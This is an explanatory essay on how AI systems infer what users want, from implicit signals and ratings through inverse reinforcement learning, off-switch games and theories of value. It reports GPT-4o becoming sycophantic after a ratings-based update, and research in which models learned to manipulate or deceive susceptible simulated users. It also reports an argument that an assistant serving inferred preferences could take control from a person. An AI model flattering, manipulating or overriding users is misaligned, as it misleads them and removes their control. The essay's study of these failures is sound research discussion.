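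To test the method, Wang and colleagues took three datasets with known ratings and hid some of the approvals, as if those users hadn't copied the answer. They measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model could explain:

| Dataset | Missing copy counts as dislike | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
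| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

Most of the improvement came from no longer treating silence as dislike, a change earlier methods had also made. The advantage was largest when few satisfied users copied anything. When 90% of them did, even the naive method performed almost as well.

The researchers simulated the missing copies, but real logs pose a harder problem. If users copy a certain kind of answer 6% of the time, perhaps 60% like it and 10% of those are ready to copy, or perhaps 10% like it and 60% of those are ready. The log shows only the product of the two rates, *yt*, which is 0.06 in both cases. Hager and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity between a story's appeal and its position on the screen. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of the four groups are correct, but no one can confirm those estimates from a log of copies alone.

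They also assume that copying an answer always means approval and leave errors such as misclicks to later work. People might copy an answer to check it, correct it or show someone an example of a bad answer.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Many users read an answer without copying it or commenting on it. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether signs of reading could replace ratings. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and kept data from 59 of them, covering 1,336 questions. The workers asked language models about topics of their own choice. About ten times a second, a website recorded their mouse positions and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking.

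For 695 of the questions, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. Reward models that used only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Accuracy was 63% without the gaze data and 61% without the mouse data. The workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it. Long answers required scrolling, so the mouse data were a fairly good record of how far someone had read.

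The gain may be smaller than nine points. The researchers chose the 50 most useful signals by looking at all the data, including the answers they later used to test the model, which tends to make a result look better than it would be on new data. With every signal included, accuracy was 61%. The workers also had to rate each answer and spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation, so they may have read more carefully than someone who wants a quick reply.

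Chang and colleagues also trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and another model scored their answers from 1 to 10. Training on the text-based predictions raised the average score by 0.12 points, and training on a version that added mouse signals but not gaze raised it by 0.35. Training on the workers' actual choices raised it by only 0.11. But the training methods differed, and only the predictions came with a level of confidence that the training could use. The comparison therefore doesn't show that mouse movements are better evidence of preference than people's own choices.

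Signals like these would spare users the trouble of rating answers, but unlike a thumbs-up, they may be collected without the user's knowledge. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

### How an update made GPT-4o flatter its users

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can mislead, even though they are explicit feedback and should not require guessing what a pause or a missing copy means. A ChatGPT update in April 2025 showed this. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April, and by 27 April it was clear that the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it pleased people at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

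OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

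A small change in the weights given to different signals can change which response training favors. Suppose a candid review of a poem scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on predicted ratings, while a flattering review scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings have 20% of the weight, the candid review scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.74. If they have 30%, the flattering one scores higher, 0.76 to 0.74, and training makes flattery more likely for everyone who uses the model. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

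The checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated tests of behaviour gave good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this trial measured ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, so the flattery rewarded in training was likely to improve the trial's results too. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

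OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It withdrew the whole update but kept ratings as a source of evidence. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also pointed users to custom instructions for shaping the model's behaviour themselves. In the later account it promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the trial results look good.

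The episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and gives no results for the same update without the ratings. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it in general.

Even so, ratings could plausibly have this effect. A user who presses thumbs-up is stating that she liked one answer, not asking the assistant to agree with her from now on, still less with everyone else. She may also be unusual in rating anything, since earlier research that Chang and colleagues cite found that only 1 to 3% of users do.

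### Users who reward the wrong answer

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied a more extreme version of the problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users where this earned better feedback. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, so its average behaviour across all users could look fine.

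Extra safety training and filtering by another language model helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler. The researchers designed the users and their weaknesses, so the experiments show that training on feedback can produce such behaviour but do not measure how often it does in real products.

Anthropic has looked for related harms in conversations with its assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million of these conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Examples include confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting her, and writing a complete message to a partner that she then seems to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

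Users rated conversations with this potential for harm more favourably than others. But when users appeared to have acted on what the assistant wrote, they tended to rate these conversations poorly. The study can't establish that the assistant's replies caused either reaction, and few users rate anything, but it suggests that the timing of a rating matters. For example, a woman may give a thumbs-up to a message that an assistant has drafted to her sister. The log will still show that rating if, after her sister replies, she wishes she had written the message herself.

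## What statements and behaviour can tell a system about a person's values

A user might give a thumbs-up to a message that an assistant wrote to her sister, then regret sending it. She may have liked the message and later changed her mind, or she may never have wanted a machine to write to her sister but was tired that evening. To choose between these explanations, a system has to infer what she wanted from what she did. Machine learning researchers were studying this problem long before chat assistants existed.

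### From behaviour to goals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total score. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task for optimal behaviour, in which the person always does what is best by her own standard. The method is useful for skills that people can demonstrate more easily than they can describe, such as driving.

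Each choice gives the system an inequality. If the news-app user opens a celebrity story instead of the science story beside it, the system concludes that

*r*(celebrity) ≥ *r*(science),

where *r* is what a story is worth to her. Scores of 1 and 0 fit this choice, as do 100 and 99, or −5 and −50. Scores of zero for everything fit this choice and any other she could make. Ng and Russell deal with sequences of acts, so their inequalities compare long-run totals, but many reward functions still fit.

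Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every score, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which story she would rather read. Watching her choose in more varied situations rules out some reward functions. To pick among the rest, designers add a criterion, such as choosing the reward function under which her actual behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by the widest margin.

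Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program can perform nearly as well as the expert it watches, judged by the expert's own reward function, without learning what that function is. This works well for a robot learning from a skilled driver. It helps the news app less, because a program that chose stories only as well as its user does could reproduce the habit in dispute.

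### Goals and decision habits

These methods assume that people choose what is best for them, perhaps with random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which covers everything that turns her goals into acts, including her biases and weaknesses. Together these produce her *policy* π, which is what she would do in every situation:

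*p*(*R*) = π.

The system can observe only π. If the news-app user keeps opening celebrity stories, all of these pairs fit:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Celebrity news | She picks what she wants |
| Science | She gives in to whatever is more tempting |
| To avoid every story she opens | She always picks what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She opens these stories whatever her goals are |

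Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A planner like the one in the last row is enough for the proof, because it produces her actual behaviour whatever her goals are. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the system knows what she would do in every situation.

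The last two rows look absurd, but choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this method by measuring a pair's simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits also determines her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The pair in the last row needs only that program and a few extra lines, so it is among the simplest. The program for the pair in the third row is nearly as short.

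A sensible explanation of a user's behaviour pairs her goals with a way of pursuing them. Reversing both gives an explanation that predicts the same behaviour and is about as long. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

A sensible account of a person is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each weakness is and when it applies. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would include many such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples. The results depend on the programming language, though they should hold in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

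One objection is that people judge each other's goals and lapses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a lapse. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone can't supply them. They hope that a system given a few such assumptions could learn the rest from data.

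Another reply is to look at how a person reaches her decisions. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Reading the program that produced her decision could show which explanation is right, but only to someone who knew what its variables stood for, and the variables in a human brain are not labelled.

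The system could also ask a user what she wants, but her answer is informative only if people usually ask for what they want. Answering is itself a behaviour, so someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted would also ask for the opposite. Most designers would more readily assume that people ask for what they want than that they click on what they want.

### Ten clicks and one request

A small calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose the app starts by assigning a probability of 50% to each of two explanations of its user's behaviour, "wants celebrity news" and "wants science but gives in". Under *Bayes' rule*, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the first explanation against the second by the probability of that evidence under the first, divided by its probability under the second.

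If both explanations predict that she will click on a celebrity story with probability 0.6, each click multiplies the odds between them by 0.6/0.6, which is 1. The odds therefore stay even however many times she clicks.

Then she writes, "Less celebrity news, please." Suppose that someone who wants celebrity news would write this with probability 0.1, and someone who wants science but gives in would write it with probability 0.7. The probability of the second explanation rises to

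0.7 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 87.5%.

The app has learned more from one sentence than from ten thousand clicks, but the result depends on the assumed 0.1 chance that a celebrity fan would ask for less. If many fans ask for less because it sounds more respectable, and the true figure is 0.5, the request raises the probability to only 58%.

Now suppose the designer assumes that someone who wants science would click on a celebrity story with probability 0.2. Each click then triples the odds that the user wants celebrity news, and ten clicks raise them to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. Her request divides the odds by 7, leaving them at about 8,400 to 1, so the app still concludes with near certainty that she wants celebrity news. Two clicks would outweigh the request.

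Each story she skips halves the odds under the designer's figures, but that doesn't correct the error. Six clicks and four skips still give about 46 to 1. A longer log with the same proportions would raise the odds the app assigns to the same wrong conclusion.

To find the right click probabilities, the designer would have to study people known to want science but give in to other content. To identify them, the designer must decide which evidence of their wishes to trust, such as what they say the next morning. That decision is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, and the designer has to make it before the app records any clicks.

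### A written goal is also evidence

Designers also state goals, usually more exactly than users do, for example by writing a reward function in code. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats that function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a final statement of it. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a function that scores grass, dirt and the target, and it works wherever she tests it. When the robot later meets lava, which she never considered, her function gives lava an arbitrary score, so the robot may drive straight into it.

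*Inverse reward design* assumes that Alice chose a function that works well in the situations she had in mind. If *r̃* is the function she wrote and *r*\* is what she really wants, then

P(*r̃* | *r*\*) ∝ e^(β × *V*),

where *V* is how much *r*\* would value the behaviour that *r̃* produces in her tests, and β represents how good she is at writing such functions. None of her test sites contained lava. A function that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour there as one that rewarded it, so her choice reveals nothing about lava. The robot should be confident about grass and uncertain about lava.

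To handle this uncertainty, the researchers had the robot consider a sample of possible reward functions and choose the route with the best worst case. If it only averaged over the functions, a few in which lava was harmless could make the shortcut look worthwhile. Suppose that, compared with going around, crossing the lava gains 2 points if it is harmless and loses 10 if it isn't. The worst case for crossing is a loss of 10, so the robot goes around.

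On simulated maps with 5% lava, this cautious robot entered the lava much less often than one that took Alice's function literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. Both robots did worse when another program had first sorted every patch into one of the terrains Alice knew about. The literal robot did worse because that program could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to explain behaviour planned on the sorted terrain using only reward functions that were weighted sums of the raw readings. The cautious robot also avoids anything else it hasn't seen, such as a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. They simulated Alice as well as the robot, so the tests don't show whether real designers make the kinds of mistake the method assumes.

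A system can treat a user's settings the same way. If the news-app user ticked "science" and left "local politics" blank in a quiet year, and the council later proposes closing her daughter's school, the blank box is poor evidence that she doesn't want to read about the proposal. The app could rely on her list for the kinds of story she probably had in mind when she made it, and ask her about the others.

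### One formula for statements and acts

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this reasoning to nearly everything a person might do. They treat each act or statement as a choice from a set of options, some of which the person may never have seen listed. The probability that she chooses option *c* is

P(*c* | *r*) = e^(β*r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ e^(β*r*(ψ(*c*′))),

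where the sum runs over all the options *c*′. The *grounding function* ψ translates an option into something the system can do, since a sentence or a button press has no reward of its own. The number β describes how reliably she picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and at very high values she never makes a mistake. With two items to compare and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model described earlier.

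To use the formula, a designer has to say what else the person could have done and what each option means:

| What she does | What she could have done | How the system translates the options |
|---|---|---|
| Switches a robot off | Left it on | The robot stops where it is, or finishes its route |
| Types "fewer celebrity stories" | Typed another request | The feeds that fit each request |
| Presses thumbs-down | Pressed thumbs-up | The answer she expected, or the one she got |
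| Keeps a carpet spotless | Walked across it | Past routes that would leave the carpet in each state |

The meaning of a request depends partly on what else the user could have asked for. If a user asks for fewer celebrity stories, an empty feed would satisfy the request, but someone who wanted an empty feed would probably have asked for one, so the system can reject that reading. The entry for thumbs-down is based on studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot by comparing its performance with what they expected, so a thumbs-up for a mediocre answer may mean only that the user expected a worse one.

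The system can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward function. Ten clicks on the same feud in one evening probably aren't, so multiplying their probabilities would give them too much weight.

The formula also can't represent someone who consistently gives in to temptation, because it never gives the less valued of two options a probability above one half. If the news-app user values science more but picks the celebrity story six times out of ten, a system that treats each click as a choice between the two will infer that she values celebrity news more, which is the same mistake as the designer's figure of 0.2.

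A designer could lower β for clicks, so that the system mostly ignores them. The designer could instead change how the system interprets each signal, so that a click means "this story now" and a request means "this kind of feed over the coming months". The user could then want both without contradiction. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model of people can lead a system to infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

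### Leaving room for a veto

An *assistance game* models a person and a machine that share one payoff. Only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn about it while acting. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes the idea as designing AI to observe people, work out what they are trying to achieve and cooperate with them. The person in this game can also act to teach the machine, unlike someone whom a program only watches. People who skip videos to train their feeds are trying something similar.

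Sharing a payoff also gives the machine a reason to let the person stop it. The simplest version is the off-switch game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the machine proposes one act and the person either allows it or switches the machine off. Suppose the news app is considering removing celebrity stories. Its user gains 1 if she wants this and loses 3 if she doesn't, and the app estimates a 60% chance that she wants it. Acting without her consent would be worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, and doing nothing would be worth 0. If the app proposes the change and she always answers correctly, she gains 0.6 on average, because she stops it whenever it would hurt her.

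The advantage depends on her judgement. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, the proposal is worth 0.6 − 1.8*e*, which falls to zero when she is wrong a third of the time. A machine that assigns a high probability to people misjudging their own interests therefore has less reason to defer to them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot that served an irrational person's inferred preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. They acknowledge that their formal model lacks a term for self-determination.

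### When to act and when to ask

The example leaves out the fact that questions interrupt people. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) shows how to account for this. Horvitz's program LookOut read a person's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in the details itself.

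Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, according to whether the system acts and whether the user wants it to. Only two differences matter for the decision to act. One is the gain from a wanted act, compared with doing nothing, and the other is the cost of an unwanted one. Acting is better than doing nothing when the probability *p* that she wants the act exceeds

*p*\* = cost / (cost + gain).

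If a wrong change loses 3 and a right one gains 1, the app needs to be more than 75% confident before changing the feed without asking. After the request for less celebrity news, it was 87.5% confident that its user wanted science, enough to justify a change if it couldn't ask. With the more sceptical figure of 58%, it should have left the feed alone.

Now suppose that the app can ask, that the question costs her 0.2 in annoyance, and that she answers correctly. The average values are:

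| Probability that she wants the change | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 87.5% | 0 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Asking is best when the probability is between 20% and about 93%, so even at 87.5% a quick question is better than acting immediately. But if a question lowered the payoff by more than 0.75, for example because she was concentrating on something else, asking would never be the best option.

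These figures are for a single decision, but a change to a feed lasts. If one answer applied for 30 mornings, with the same gain or loss each morning, asking would be best at any level of confidence from about 0.7% to 99.8%. Asking about a standing preference is therefore much more worthwhile than asking about tomorrow's top story, as long as the answer doesn't go out of date.

The thresholds also depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted act is more disruptive when a person is absorbed in another task, and less disruptive when she has a large screen, because a window opened by mistake covers less of her work. When she is in a hurry, she loses more if the system fails to help, so it should act at a lower probability that she wants help. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long message, because users preferred to finish reading first. When it couldn't identify the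 day of a meeting, it opened the whole week instead of guessing. The news app could likewise replace one celebrity story out of five before removing them all.

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the system does. It is less useful if the user doesn't yet know the field well enough to answer, or if the system's own recommendations have shaped her answer. In such cases, doing less may be better than asking. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) recommends this for suggesting places to visit, where the user pays for the journey even if she dislikes the place. When the net benefit is doubtful, the system should make no suggestion or choose one less likely to leave her worse off.

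LookOut's users could set the values of the outcomes or the thresholds. This let them state how confident the program had to be before it acted on its guesses. If a company sets the values or thresholds instead, it may count its own revenue from a click as part of the gain.

### Which standard should count

These methods can improve a system's estimate of what its user wants. They leave open whether satisfying her wants is the right aim. IEAI (2026), an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, reports that most widely deployed AI systems rest on an assumption, stated or not, that acting in line with people's preferences means acting in line with their values. Gabriel compares several possible aims and finds difficulties with each:

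| Aim | What the news app would follow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her request for science | Literal readings, and requests she makes in ignorance |
| Revealed preferences | Her clicks | People choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | Nobody can observe this |
| Wellbeing | What is good for her | Her interests may conflict with other people's |
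| Values | Moral principles | People disagree about which ones, and about who should choose |

Gabriel objects to relying on revealed preferences for reasons other than addiction and ignorance. Logs contain little about rare situations such as emergencies, when a person's wishes may matter most. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. A system that served only the preferences they reveal could help keep them in that position.

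Informed preferences correct some mistakes, but the system has to estimate what the user would choose if better informed, and two designers might estimate this differently. A person can also know all the facts and still want to hurt someone. Gabriel considers wellbeing more promising, because people broadly agree that it includes health, security, education, autonomy and relationships. Concern for these goods can justify keeping weight-loss videos from someone with an eating disorder, but it doesn't determine whether the news-app user should read about comets or actors.

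In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) make a similar criticism of research on recommender systems. Researchers in this field commonly say that systems estimate users' preferences to recommend items that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. If so, predicting clicks or interpreting requests more accurately wouldn't establish that users are better off. They propose a research programme to supply the missing theory of welfare.

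*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. People already judge doctors and librarians partly by such standards. A doctor who prescribed whatever patients asked for would be failing at the job, even if the patients were satisfied. For a news app, the standards might include correcting false stories and explaining why a story is at the top.

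Users can also know shared standards in advance, whereas they can't inspect a system's private estimate of their welfare. But feeds and assistants are new, and people haven't settled what their roles require. The companies that run them would probably have more influence in any negotiation than the people who use them. A standard for a role also leaves many choices open. A good librarian, for example, still has to find out what each reader came for. Preferences would still guide such choices, within the limits the standards set.

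Part of the dispute may come from asking people the wrong questions. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as the criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake, whereas preferences depend on what people currently understand about their options. The news-app user might say that she likes to learn how people do difficult things. This criterion could favour an article on comet research and one on an actor preparing for a role, but not a report of the actor's wedding. If so, both "science" and "celebrity" were the wrong categories. Her account would still be only evidence of her criterion, since she might be flattering herself.

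### Evidence and authority

A signal can be good evidence about a person without giving anyone the right to decide what the system does, and a person can have that right even when her statements are poor evidence. Suppose a news app estimated a 95% chance that its user would enjoy celebrity stories more than the science stories she asked for. Her request would then be poor evidence of what she would enjoy. But the feed is hers, and she may accept enjoying it less for reasons she doesn't have to explain. The estimate could justify telling her about the prediction, but not refusing her request.

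Gabriel's argument relies on an old distinction between facts and values. Studying what people do or believe can't by itself establish what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. A company that trains a system on good conduct still has to decide whose conduct counts as good. Similarly, developers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far a request should change the app's estimate, but not to decide whether the app should obey it. The rules that rank a user's edits above her clicks, or a developer's instructions above the user's, are decisions about authority, even if the people who wrote them also consider the edits or instructions better evidence.

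One practical approach is to let the user's instructions and the relevant standards limit what the system may do, and to use evidence from her behaviour to choose among the permitted actions. If she bans celebrity news, a news app could still use her clicks to decide which science stories to show. The app would need evidence to interpret the ban, but it couldn't use a high predicted click rate as a reason to ignore the ban.

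A user's authority also has limits. Jeon and colleagues suggest that people might reasonably adapt a home robot to their own preferences, while the designers of a self-driving car may need to fix some constraints in advance. Even if the designers had excellent evidence that a passenger sincerely wanted the car to go faster past a school, her wish wouldn't entitle her to put children at risk.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to consider a single person giving instructions to a system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should also take account of the preferences, goals and wellbeing of people other than the user. Gabriel points out that some preferences concern how others live, and some are malicious. A system that counted every preference equally could restrict a minority's freedom because the majority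 dislikes them.

Adding up benefits and harms doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose a local news app can show 200 readers a rumour about a teacher's private life. Each reader gets enjoyment worth 1, and the teacher suffers harm worth 100. The total is +100, so a system that maximised the total would show the rumour. Someone who thinks the teacher has a right to privacy would reject this even if there were 2,000 readers. Gabriel explains that rights in this sense protect individuals from being outweighed by a collective benefit, and that they may be difficult to guarantee in a system that learns by maximising a score.

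Gabriel therefore favours principles that leave people free to direct a system within limits that protect others, such as John Stuart Mill's rule that people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Since people hold different reasonable views, he argues that the main task is to choose the principles fairly, not to prove one moral theory true. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* likewise calls for principles that people agree on collectively, so that some don't impose their views on the rest. The teacher may not use the app, in which case its settings and logs contain nothing from her. She can influence what it does only if the people who choose its principles consult her or someone who represents her interests.
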